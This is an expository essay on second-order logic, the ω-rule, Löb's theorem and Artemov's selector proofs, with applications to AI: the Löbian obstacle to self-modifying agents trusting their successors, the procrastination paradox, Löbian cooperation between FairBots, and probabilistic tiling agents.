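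1. Call a set of pairs good if it contains the pair of zeros, and contains (S(x), S(y)) whenever it contains (x, y). Let F be the set of pairs that belong to every good set. F is itself good, and no smaller good set lies inside it.
2. In F, the zero of N has only one partner, the zero of M. If it had another partner, we could remove that pair and still have a good set, because 0 is not a successor.
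3. Suppose that x has exactly one partner, y. Then S(y) is a partner of S(x). If S(x) had another partner, we could remove that pair too, because S(x) is the successor only of x, and x has no partner except y.
4. So the members of N with exactly one partner form a set that contains 0, and contains S(x) whenever it contains x. By the induction axiom, this set is the whole of N.
5. The same argument with N and M exchanged shows that every member of M has exactly one partner.

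The usual equations define addition and multiplication in terms of successors, so the pairing also preserves these operations. Every arithmetical sentence therefore has the same truth value in all models of the second-order axioms, so either it or its negation follows from the axioms, in the sense of being true in every model. Con(PA) follows in this sense, and so does either Goldbach's conjecture or its negation.

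The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) explains that second-order axioms can also fix the real numbers, and that a second-order version of ZFC settles even the continuum hypothesis in this sense, though we don't know which way.

### What second-order logic costs

Finitely many axioms in second-order logic fix the natural numbers and so settle every arithmetical question, but not everything that follows from them can have a proof that a program can check. If it did, a program could answer every arithmetical question by searching through the proofs, and so solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The same is true of any other logic in which finitely many axioms fix the natural numbers.

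If we add the symbol c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on to the second-order axioms, the result has no model, so it entails a contradiction. But no finite subset of these axioms entails one, and a proof can use only finitely many axioms, so no sound proof can derive the contradiction.

Per Lindström proved that first-order logic is a maximal logic satisfying both the compactness theorem and the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Characterization theorems for logics*). The latter implies that a countable set of axioms with an infinite model also has a countable one. PlanetMath's *Lindström's theorem* (2013) gives another version, which replaces compactness with the requirement that a program can list the valid sentences.

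Some stronger logics still have checkable proofs. First-order logic with the added phrase "there are uncountably many" has a complete proof system, but it cannot fix the natural numbers, for the reason given above.

The usual proof system for second-order logic includes "comprehension" axioms, which state that for any formula there is a set of exactly the objects that satisfy it. A program can check these proofs, but some statements that follow from the axioms have no proof. In 1950 Leon Henkin showed that the system is complete under a different interpretation. In a Henkin model, the set variables range over a collection of subsets that must satisfy the comprehension axioms but need not include every subset, and a sentence has a proof exactly if it is true in all such models.

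Under Henkin semantics, nonstandard numbers return. In a nonstandard Henkin model, the set of standard numbers is missing from the model's collection of sets, so the induction axiom does not apply to it. We cannot add an axiom stating that no subsets are missing. The obvious attempt, "for every set X there is a set Y with the same members", is true in every Henkin model, because X ranges only over the sets in the collection.

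Simpson (1999), in *second-order logic is a myth*, argues that second-order logic with Henkin's interpretation is really first-order logic. Wehr (2013), in *First Order Logic*, similarly describes axiomatic type theories as first-order theories with several kinds of variable. Simpson thinks second-order logic with the full interpretation should not count as logic, because it does not provide "any method for moving from premises to conclusions".

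Shipman (2015) similarly points out in *Second-order logic and neo-logicism* that, under the full interpretation of second-order logic, either a strong mathematical statement or its negation is a logical truth, but we can't tell which without better rules of proof. Whether to call this "logic" is a matter of taste, but the lack of such rules matters to anyone who wants an answer.

### Infinite proofs and infinite sentences

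There are other ways to settle every arithmetical question. The simplest is to take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. But no program can recognise these axioms, and they still have nonstandard models.

Another way is to add the ω-rule to PA. Under this rule, if we have proved φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on for every standard number, we may conclude "for every n, φ(n)". Hilbert proposed a version of it in 1931. With the ω-rule, every true sentence has a proof:

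- We can rewrite any sentence so that "not" applies only to equations. A calculation is enough to prove any true sentence that does not contain "for every" or "there is".
- If "there is an n such that φ(n)" is true, then φ(n) is true for some particular n, and a proof of that sentence is enough.
- If "for every n, φ(n)" is true, then φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all true, and the ω-rule combines their proofs.

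The ω-rule also makes PA + ¬Con(PA) inconsistent. For each number n, that theory proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA, so the rule gives Con(PA).

But a proof can now have infinitely many steps. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture could consist of the calculations 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and so on without end. We could replace this list with a program that generates it, and Joseph Shoenfield showed in 1959 that every true arithmetical sentence still has a proof of this kind. But to check such a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, we would have to know that for every even number above 2, the program finds two primes that add up to it, which is the conjecture itself. Turing's ordinal notations had the same problem.

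Infinitary logic allows infinitely long sentences instead. One of them fixes the standard numbers at once:

For every x, x = 0 or x = 1 or x = 2 or x = 3 or ...

The version that allows countably many "and"s and "or"s has a complete system of proofs, but these proofs can be infinitely long too.

We can avoid infinite sentences by adding the phrase "there are only finitely many" to first-order logic. The axiom "every number has only finitely many smaller numbers" then rules out nonstandard numbers. This is a much smaller addition than variables for arbitrary sets, and its meaning does not depend on hard questions like the continuum hypothesis. But the argument from the halting problem still applies.

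| Axioms and rules | Do they describe only the standard numbers? | Do they settle every arithmetical sentence? | Can a program check the proofs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | No | No | Yes |
| Second-order axioms, Henkin's interpretation | No | No | Yes |
| All true sentences of arithmetic | No | Yes | No |
| PA with the ω-rule | No | Yes | No |
| PA with "only finitely many" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second-order axioms, full interpretation | Yes | Yes | No |
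| Infinitary logic | Yes | Yes | No |

The ω-rule has "No" in the second column because it proves exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and these have nonstandard models. In the last three rows, "settle" means the answer is the same in every model.

Väänänen (2001), in *Second-Order Logic and Foundations of Mathematics*, describes the same trade-off for second-order logic. The logic can characterise the central concepts of mathematics under its full interpretation, but it then relies entirely on informal reasoning, and a weaker interpretation takes away much of its expressive power.

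Väänänen (2012), in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?*, finds it very difficult to see any real difference between second-order logic and set theory as foundations. A mathematician who believes that every statement about the real numbers is true or false still has to find out which. The evidence will be a proof, and it would be surprising if that proof could not be written in the standard system of second-order rules. The proved statement would then also hold in all Henkin models. This seems right about mathematical practice, but it does not explain how we manage to talk about the standard numbers.

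### Can a machine have the standard numbers in mind?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, took up this question in a series of posts on LessWrong in 2012 and 2013. In *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, he explains induction by imagining someone who answers "yes" or "no" for each object. Suppose the person answers "yes" for 0 and for the successor of anything that gets a "yes", but "no" for some object. First-order induction rules out such answers only if a formula can define them, while second-order induction rules them out however they are chosen, even at random.

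The economist Steven Landsburg criticised an earlier post in the series. Landsburg (2012), in *Accounting for Numbers*, makes three main objections:

- Second-order logic "is not logic", because no computer can check which conclusions follow. We have to understand what the sentences mean before we can draw the conclusions, so we cannot use the conclusions to explain the meaning.
- Dedekind's theorem needs a good deal of set theory, so the explanation takes sets for granted instead of numbers.
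- Anyone who understands what a proof is already understands sequences of steps, and therefore knows a lot about numbers.

Landsburg concludes that numbers are "out there" and that our intuition gives us direct access to them. The criticisms are stronger than this conclusion, which leaves open how intuition could pick out the standard numbers and whether a machine could do the same. The first objection also needs qualifying, as Landsburg later did on LessWrong, because computers can check proofs in second-order logic, though only with rules that cannot derive every logical consequence.

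One reply to Landsburg was that second-order induction is still useful for resolving misunderstandings. Suppose someone claims that the "small" natural numbers include 0, and include x + 1 whenever they include x, but are not all the natural numbers. We can infer from the induction axiom that this person is using "natural number" in a different sense from ours. Another commenter correctly objected that set theory lets us say the same thing.

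Väänänen's idea of "internal categoricity" makes this reply more precise. Suppose Alice and Bob each have their own numbers, and both accept induction for sets defined in their combined vocabulary. They can then carry out Dedekind's argument with the ordinary, checkable rules and prove that their numbers match, without relying on the full interpretation. But both might be using the same nonstandard numbers, and they could not discover this by proof.

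Another LessWrong user, cousin_it, had raised a more practical objection in an earlier discussion. We can treat any system with a proof checker as a first-order theory with several kinds of variable, so a machine that uses such a system gets none of the claimed benefits of second-order logic, such as a unique model of the integers. The objection holds for theorems. It leads to a good question, which cousin_it also asked: how do people come to believe that PA is about the integers and PA + ¬Con(PA) is not?

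Yudkowsky's later posts suggest a reason to think in second-order terms anyway. We expect a real machine that searches for contradictions in PA to run forever, which makes sense if time consists only of standard steps. But ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so a reasoner that believes ZFC's arithmetical theorems will also expect the machine to run forever. Yudkowsky replies that we don't revise our idea of time whenever we adopt a stronger theory, and that we seem to assume standard time all along. This is a fair description of how we think, but it doesn't let a machine prove anything more.

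The other reason is simplicity. The second-order axiom gives a single reason why infinitely many separate induction axioms are all true, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence. This is a good argument for looking for a unified principle, but that principle does not need the full second-order interpretation. The theory ACA₀, for example, has finitely many axioms and proves all of PA's induction axioms, and a program can check its proofs.

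We could instead define the natural numbers as the ones we can calculate with, but this definition relies on the idea of "finite", which we were trying to explain. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can perform addition in a countable nonstandard model of PA, so among countable models, requiring that a program can add leaves only the standard numbers. However, the program has to finish each calculation in a finite number of steps.

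A machine can still have good reason to prefer PA to PA + ¬Con(PA). A trial-and-error machine that looks for counterexamples will accept Con(PA) and never have to retract it, even if it cannot represent the standard numbers uniquely. But its preference comes from how it forms beliefs, not from a proof.

### The aliens' box

Incompleteness may also limit what a machine can learn from experience. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is an idealised way of predicting observations by considering every program that could produce them. It gives each n-bit program an initial probability of about 2^(−n), rules out programs that conflict with the observations, and uses the rest to predict what comes next.

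No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, but many people regard it as an ideal that real learners should approximate. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, questions this with a story. Aliens offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question an hour, and give us one as a free sample. Scientists test it in every way they can and find nothing wrong. Many people are ready to buy one, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. This AI uses Solomonoff induction, which considers only computable worlds, so it gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero and concludes that the sample has been right so far by chance.

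Most of us would eventually believe the aliens. We could try to repair the AI by letting its hypotheses include programs that can consult a halting box. But it would then give probability zero to a more powerful box that solves the halting problem for those programs. Dai had also proposed measuring the complexity of a possible world by its shortest description in the language of set theory. That measure fails for a box that decides the truth of every statement in that language, since by Tarski's theorem the truth of its statements cannot be defined within the language. The same problem arises for any other fixed language that can express enough arithmetic.

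In later posts on LessWrong, Dai added an argument based on Berry's paradox. For any method P of assigning probabilities to whole numbers, there is a smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1 in 10^1,000,000. That description is short, so if P favoured everything with a short description, it would give the number a higher probability. P therefore fails to favour some numbers that have short descriptions. Critics replied that such a description is not a program for computing the number. Dai answered that we cannot be sure physics is computable, so a device that finds the number might exist.

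However, the AI in the story is less foolish than it seems. Suppose we ask the box whether each of the first million programs in some standard list halts. A program can reproduce the box's answers from just the number of these programs that halt. It runs them all side by side until that many have stopped, then answers "never halts" for the rest. The number has at most 20 binary digits, so Solomonoff induction gives the million correct answers a probability of at least about one in a million, times a constant that depends on the rest of the program. Random guessing would give them a probability of 2^(−1,000,000). For two million programs, the reproducing program needs only about one more bit.

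So the AI would attribute the box's success to a very good imitation rather than luck. The imitation might need an enormous number of steps, but Solomonoff induction does not penalise slow programs. For example, the AI could consider the possibility that its world is a computer simulation that pauses while the computer works out each answer.

More generally, suppose a k-bit program can imitate the predictions of a person who comes to believe in the box. Solomonoff induction then always gives the observations at least about 2^(−k) times the probability that the person gives them. Any early advantage the person has is therefore limited, however long the tests go on. A computable learner can also copy the person and predict that any program will keep running if the box indicates that it never halts.

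The person could never have conclusive evidence either. A false box might answer "never halts" for every program that runs for more than 10^(10^100) steps, and we would never catch its mistakes. Although we would not have ruled out the alternatives, we would prefer the aliens' explanation because it is simpler.

These replies are convincing if we care only about predicting observations, but less so if our decisions depend on whether a program really runs forever, which we can never observe. Someone might reasonably pay for a box that is always right but not for one that is right only about programs that stop soon enough for us to notice. A learner that assigns probability zero to the true oracle cannot properly distinguish between these boxes.

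It could do better by extending its language. If we add a word for "true in L" to a language L, along with axioms for that word, the extended language can describe the box. A person who takes the aliens seriously seems to do something similar. But as Yudkowsky pointed out in reply to Dai, truth for any collection of languages combined is not definable in any of them. If a fixed program makes all the extensions, we can combine the results into one larger language, which cannot define a box that decides all the truths of that larger language.

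## Can a reasoner trust its own proofs, or those of a successor?

When we prove something in a theory T, we usually believe it, and so rely on the principle that whatever T proves is true. A machine that acts on its proofs relies on the same principle. This matters most when the machine has to decide whether to let another program act on proofs that nobody has seen yet. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that T already proves.

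### Löb's theorem

Write □A for the arithmetical sentence stating that T proves A. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to ¬□G. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that is equivalent to □H. Does T prove it? Martin Löb answered the question in 1955 with a more general theorem:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

Since T proves □H → H, it also proves H. Similarly, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it proves the conjecture itself. Most of us, by contrast, accept that conditional without knowing whether the conjecture is true.

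The proof uses three facts about □, called the derivability conditions, which hold for any T with enough arithmetic and a little induction:

- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because checking a proof is a finite calculation that can be carried out in T, and D3 is the same fact proved inside T. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.

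Now suppose that T proves □A → A. By diagonalisation there is a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → A). T then proves each of the following:

1. L → (□L → A), from the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → A), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → A, from line 6 and the assumption that T proves □A → A.
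8. L, from line 7 and the choice of L.
9. □L, from line 8 by D1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The sentence L resembles the paradoxical "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", with "provable" in place of "true".

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 = 1 is false, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), it proves 0 = 1.

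Löb's theorem does not prevent a reasoner working in T from using a proof it already has. Given an actual proof of A in T, T proves A, and no question of trust arises. The difficulty is only with proofs the reasoner must rely on before seeing them.

### Two programs and a switch

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that a machine that builds another machine is in exactly this position. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, examines how an agent could approve a successor of the same design, which could approve another, and so on, like tiles covering a floor.

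Suppose that a program A looks after a dam. Tomorrow a reading r of the water level will arrive, and flipping a switch will open the gate. Leaving the switch alone is always safe, but flipping it is safe at some readings and floods the valley at others. Let Safe(r) be the sentence "flipping the switch at reading r floods nothing". A acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It is slow, so it considers installing a faster program B, which will flip the switch at reading r only if it finds a proof of Safe(r) in T. A would like to reason as follows:

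1. If B flips the switch at r, then T proves Safe(r). (A can prove this by examining B's code.)
2. If T proves Safe(r), then Safe(r) is true.
3. So B flips the switch only when that is safe, and installing B is safe.

We would give this argument for trusting B, but A has to give it in T. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 2 for a particular reading r only if it already proves Safe(r). To use step 2 for every reading, A would need T to prove that flipping the switch is always safe, in which case B would have no decision to make. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

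*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a more general version. Its agent has a default action and a clever component that it does not fully trust. This component may suggest another action, together with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. A simple verifier checks the proof, and if the proof fails, the agent takes the default. This design is attractive because only the verifier and the theory need to be trustworthy. But an agent that uses ZFC cannot use the argument that persuaded its designers to justify replacing itself with another agent of this kind.

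If B always stops and there are only finitely many readings, A could avoid step 2 by running B on every reading and checking any proofs that B finds. But A would then be doing all of B's work in advance, and B was installed because A is too slow for that. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the general point the "Vingean principle": an agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. Fallenstein and Soares call such reasoning Vingean reflection. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win. For a program like A, this means proving statements about "every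 action that B might take" without naming any of the actions.

Requiring A to prove only that an action is acceptable, meaning that it is safe or that T proves it acceptable, would let every action through. (Diagonalisation makes this circular definition possible.) A would avoid the obstacle of getting from "provably acceptable" to "safe". But T can prove from the definition, for each action, that if T proves the action acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, including opening the gate during a flood.

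### Successors with weaker theories

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus a reflection principle for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can carry out step 2 for a successor that uses T₆. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the agent can rewrite itself only seven times in this way before its successors reach T₀.

Starting from an infinite stage does not remove the limit. An agent that uses T(ω), which combines all the Tₙ, can approve only successors that use some particular Tₙ, and n then decreases along the chain of successors until it reaches 0. The successors also lose mathematical ability. For example, an agent that uses PA with uniform reflection can prove Goodstein's theorem, but a successor that uses PA alone cannot.

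Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution particularly satisfactory, although the limit on the number of rewrites is a weaker objection than it seems. We can describe Tₙ as easily for n = 10^100 as for n = 7, and an agent that started at n = 10^100 and rewrote itself a billion times per second would not run out of rewrites in the lifetime of any star. More seriously, no agent in the sequence can trust an exact copy of itself. Two agents that use the same theory could not rely on each other's future proofs either.

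### The procrastination paradox

If we add an axiom to T stating that whatever T proves, including with this axiom, is true, the resulting theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares give an example where the same kind of self-trust goes wrong without the technicalities of formal proofs.

An agent wants a certain button to be pressed at some time, and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons:

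"Suppose that I don't press the button now. At the next step, either I will press it, or I will have found an argument that it will be pressed later even if I wait. Either way, the button will be pressed. So I can wait."

The agent waits, and since every later step is the same, it waits forever. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove that a later argument for waiting would be correct, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". A method that gives agents more trust in their successors must therefore avoid giving them too much trust.

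In the Alignment Forum discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one commenter objects that the agent has made the ordinary mistake of using induction without a base case. The button gets pressed if the agent's universe is finite, or if the agent builds in some ordering under which its chain of successors has to end. With a deadline of 100 steps, for example, each successor would have fewer steps left, and the last one would have to press. The diagnosis is good, but the remedy is the same as using weaker and weaker theories, and it does not help an agent that wants to trust its successors indefinitely.

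### Trust that does not run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for an infinite sequence of theories in which each trusts the one above it instead of the one below. Suppose that T₀ has an axiom scheme stating that whatever T₁ proves is true, T₁ has the same scheme for T₂, and so on. No theory trusts itself directly, but if they all follow the same pattern, we can turn any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁ by raising every index by 1. T₀ can prove this, so it proves that its own theorems are true and is therefore inconsistent.

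The first workaround has each Tₙ extend PA with the assumption that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, provided that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For each particular n, Tₙ can prove that this condition holds, and so that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. To raise all the indices at once, T₀ would have to prove that the condition holds for every n. That statement is Con(ZFC), which T₀ cannot prove. The theories are consistent, and an agent can use them to approve an endless series of successors. But T₀ proves that if ZFC were consistent, the indices could all be raised and a contradiction would follow. T₀ therefore proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which is a strange thing for an agent to believe.

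Some false belief of this kind is unavoidable. In any infinite sequence of theories where each proves, for every sentence, that the sentence holds if the next theory proves it, all the theories are unsound. Roughly, if they were sound, we could give them to a series of agents with a button. Each agent would correctly prove that a later agent will press the button, yet none would ever press it, which is a contradiction.

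Fallenstein found that agents can avoid the problem by restricting their trust to proofs of Π1 sentences. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each Tₙ proves that all Π1 sentences provable in Tₙ₊₁ are true. If a program can compute what happens in the agent's environment, "The AI has not destroyed the world by step t, for any t" is a Π1 sentence, but "The button will be pressed at some step" is not. So agents can trust an unlimited series of successors to never do something, but can't trust them to eventually do something.

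This also covers some goals that depend on total reward over time. Suppose an agent receives between 0 and 1 units of reward at each step, and later rewards are discounted enough to keep the total finite. Rewards after step t can then change the total by at most a known amount, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. Fallenstein and Soares use this bound to write "this action is at least as good as the default" as a Π1 sentence, as long as the rewards and discounts are computable.

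Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second workaround uses a single theory with an extra symbol κ, which stands for some natural number. Its new axioms state that if κ > 0 and the theory proves A, then A is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. We can show that these axioms are consistent with any κ we like:

1. If κ = 0, the new axioms are true, because their condition fails.
2. If all the axioms are true when κ = n, everything the theory proves is true when κ = n.
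3. The axioms are therefore also true when κ = n + 1.

When a successor proves that a plan is safe for κ steps, its builder can conclude that the plan is safe for κ − 1 steps. From outside the theory, we can take κ to be as large as we want, so the trust need not run out in practice. But the theory does not prove that κ is large, or even that κ > 0, and it is hard to say what an agent using the theory would be assuming about the world.

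These results matter for the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It is a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it proves that doing so is better than continuing to run its current code. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it can't approve another Gödel machine with the same theory, for the usual reason. It also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing. It can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and if it is, the machine could continue, "prove" that any policy is an improvement, and adopt one that happens to be the best possible.

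### Does trust have to be a theorem?

Another response, which people have debated at length on LessWrong, is that A doesn't need to prove that B is trustworthy, and that the obstacle disappears once we drop this demand. Anyone who acts on proofs in T already assumes that T is sound. Unsurprisingly, T cannot prove this assumption, because it is about how T's symbols relate to the world. A can make the same assumption about B's proofs, since it makes no difference who found them.

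If A's assumption that T is sound never affects its actions, A behaves as before and still does not install B. If the assumption does affect them, A is in effect using a larger theory, T′, which consists of T and the assumption. A can then approve successors that use T, but not successors that use T′, as A itself does. Requiring every agent to act only on proofs in T would not help, because installing B is also an action, so A could not use its assumption to decide whether to do it.

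I find this reply convincing against the claim that nothing needs to change.

 

But a designer can build the trust into the rule for acting. Suppose A may take any action if T proves two things: that the action does no harm in itself, and that any program it installs follows the same rule. A can check the second condition by examining code, and never has to prove that T is sound. If T is sound, which the designer must take on trust, no program in the series ever does harm. However, no successor may switch to a better theory or a different way of reasoning, which commenters on LessWrong recognised as a drawback of rules like this one. The rule also does not ensure that anything useful gets done, so A and its successors could put off pressing the button forever.

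Recent work on AI still treats the obstacle as an open problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses it as one of the difficulties agents face in delegating safely to more capable successors. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that it forbids the full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. That conclusion is too strong if it covers every useful guarantee. The obstacle prevents A from endorsing in advance whatever a successor with the same theory will prove, but A may still be able to prove that B never opens the gate more than halfway, if B's code limits the motor.

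### Can PA prove its own consistency after all?

The logician Sergei Artemov questions the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), he argues that the single sentence Con(PA) distorts the original idea of consistency, which is that no actual, finite derivation ends in a contradiction. Con(PA) begins with "for every x", and in a nonstandard model x can also be a nonstandard number that codes no real derivation. Artemov represents consistency by an infinite list of sentences instead, called a scheme:

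- 0 does not code a proof in PA of 0 = 1.
- 1 does not code a proof in PA of 0 = 1.
- 2 does not code a proof in PA of 0 = 1, and so on.

PA was already known to prove each of these, since each is a finite calculation. Artemov wants one finite object that covers them all. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) defines a proof of a scheme as a pair consisting of a selector and a verifier. The selector is a simple kind of program that turns each number n into a proof in PA of the nth sentence. The verifier is a proof in PA that the selector always succeeds. A computer can check whether a given pair is such a proof.

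Artemov shows that PA proves its consistency scheme in this sense. His selector uses the fact that any single derivation contains only formulas of limited complexity. PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, though not for all its sentences at once. So for each n, PA can prove that every line of the derivation is true, and therefore that the last line is not 0 = 1.

The theorem is correct and does not conflict with Gödel's, because PA still does not prove Con(PA). *Provability of Consistency* (2026) states that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. Whether the result answers Gödel depends on what we wanted from a consistency proof. The verifier establishes that, for every n, PA *proves* that n does not code a contradiction. To conclude that no n codes one, we have to assume that what PA proves here is true, which is the kind of assumption we were trying to justify.

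A cruder selector also meets Artemov's formal definition for any theory with enough arithmetic. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the calculation as a proof that n does not. If so, it extends that proof of 0 = 1 to a proof that n does not code one, since everything follows from a contradiction. PA + ¬Con(PA) therefore "proves its own consistency" in Artemov's sense, even though it also proves that it is inconsistent. Artemov's own selector is more informative, because it gives a reason why the derivation cannot end in 0 = 1, but the formal definition does not require such a reason.

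Selector proofs are not trivial, however. If ZFC is consistent, PA proves every sentence in the consistency scheme for ZFC, but it has no selector proof of the scheme. If it had one, PA could prove that if PA is consistent, then so is ZFC. Since ZFC proves Con(PA), ZFC would then prove its own consistency. In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) finds many schemes that have no selector proof in PA even though PA proves every instance. Gadsby also describes a "firm upper limit on Artemov's program", but thinks that selector proofs could be useful for showing that one theory is consistent if another is. For example, PA has selector proofs of consistency for some theories that extend it with weakened consistency statements.

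None of this helps A justify installing B. Once B has found a particular proof of Safe(r), A can check it without any selector. But to install B before then, A needs the general statement that B's proofs are reliable. If A accepted general statements on the basis of selector proofs, it would in effect be adding a reflection principle to its theory.

### Programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem can also create trust between programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then two such programs would defect if their code differed by even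 a comment.

*Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a less fragile program called FairBot, which searches for a proof of limited length that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, it seems that each will wait for a proof about the other until both searches fail. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict the outcome without hints got it wrong at first.

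Let C be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose for now that there is no limit on proof length. If T proves C, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. T can prove this implication from the programs' code, so T proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, T proves C, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Real programs must eventually stop searching for proofs, so Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem. In the form given in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), it concerns a statement φ(k) about a number k. Suppose that T proves, for all large enough k, that if φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ(k) is true. Then for all large enough k, φ(k) has such a proof. This works because one general proof covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as k has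 digits. Two FairBots with a large enough limit on proof length therefore cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

The same theorem that prevents A from trusting B allows the FairBots to trust each other, because a proof that they cooperate makes them cooperate. The safety of opening the gate, by contrast, does not depend on anyone proving it. FairBot also takes no risk if T is sound, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will.

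*Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked Löbian cooperation by machine. It also describes a rival approach in which each program runs the other's code and responds to the result. To keep the two from simulating each other forever, each sometimes acts without running a simulation. Supporters of this approach consider it more robust, and it is easier to understand.

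### Agents that weigh probabilities

Agents need not act only on proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to fill this gap for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the opportunity.

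Demski and colleagues study agents that use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation one is in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every possible observation. If the world is fair, meaning that rewards depend only on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the two are equally good.

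Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later decision. In another version of the theory, the agent chooses each action separately, but this can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, so it might well want to modify itself.

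We can rule out these cases by assuming that the agent coordinates well with itself. But as Demski and colleagues admit, this comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what we wanted to explain. They therefore look for assumptions that describe the agent's reasoning more closely. One is, roughly, that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a choice to its later self as by fixing it now.

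A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, points out that the resulting theorem requires logical omniscience, meaning the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This is awkward for a theory of trust in smarter successors, since a successor could not surprise such an agent by proving something new. The follow-up lets the agent misjudge how good its later choices will be. If it underestimates them by at most ε, it never prefers self-modification by more than ε. For an agent that learns, and under further assumptions about what it learns, the average size of this preference shrinks to zero. This guarantee covers only the long run, so the agent might still want to replace its later self early on, while its estimates are poor.

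## What should a reasoner believe about a statement its axioms do not settle?

If a Π1 sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, is independent of a theory T with enough arithmetic, then it is true, because T can refute any false Π1 sentence by checking a counterexample. Likewise, an independent Σ1 sentence is false. This helps only when we know that a sentence is independent, and we usually don't. T itself cannot prove that an independent Π1 sentence is independent. If T proved that it does not refute the sentence, it could use the same reasoning to prove the sentence, which would then not be independent. Con(ZFC), for example, is independent of ZFC only if ZFC is consistent, so to know that it is independent we would already have to know that it is true.

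More complicated sentences have no such shortcut. A Π2 sentence, such as the twin prime conjecture, has the form "for every number there is another number such that the pair passes some mechanical check." No finite calculation can prove or refute such a sentence, and we could not infer whether it is true from its independence of PA. Goodstein's theorem is a true Π2 sentence that PA does not settle. ¬Con(PA) is a false one, if we put an unused "for every number" in front of it. People even disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value.

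A reasoner usually doesn't know whether its axioms settle an open question, so it needs some other kind of evidence.

### Does the lack of a contradiction support Con(ZFC)?

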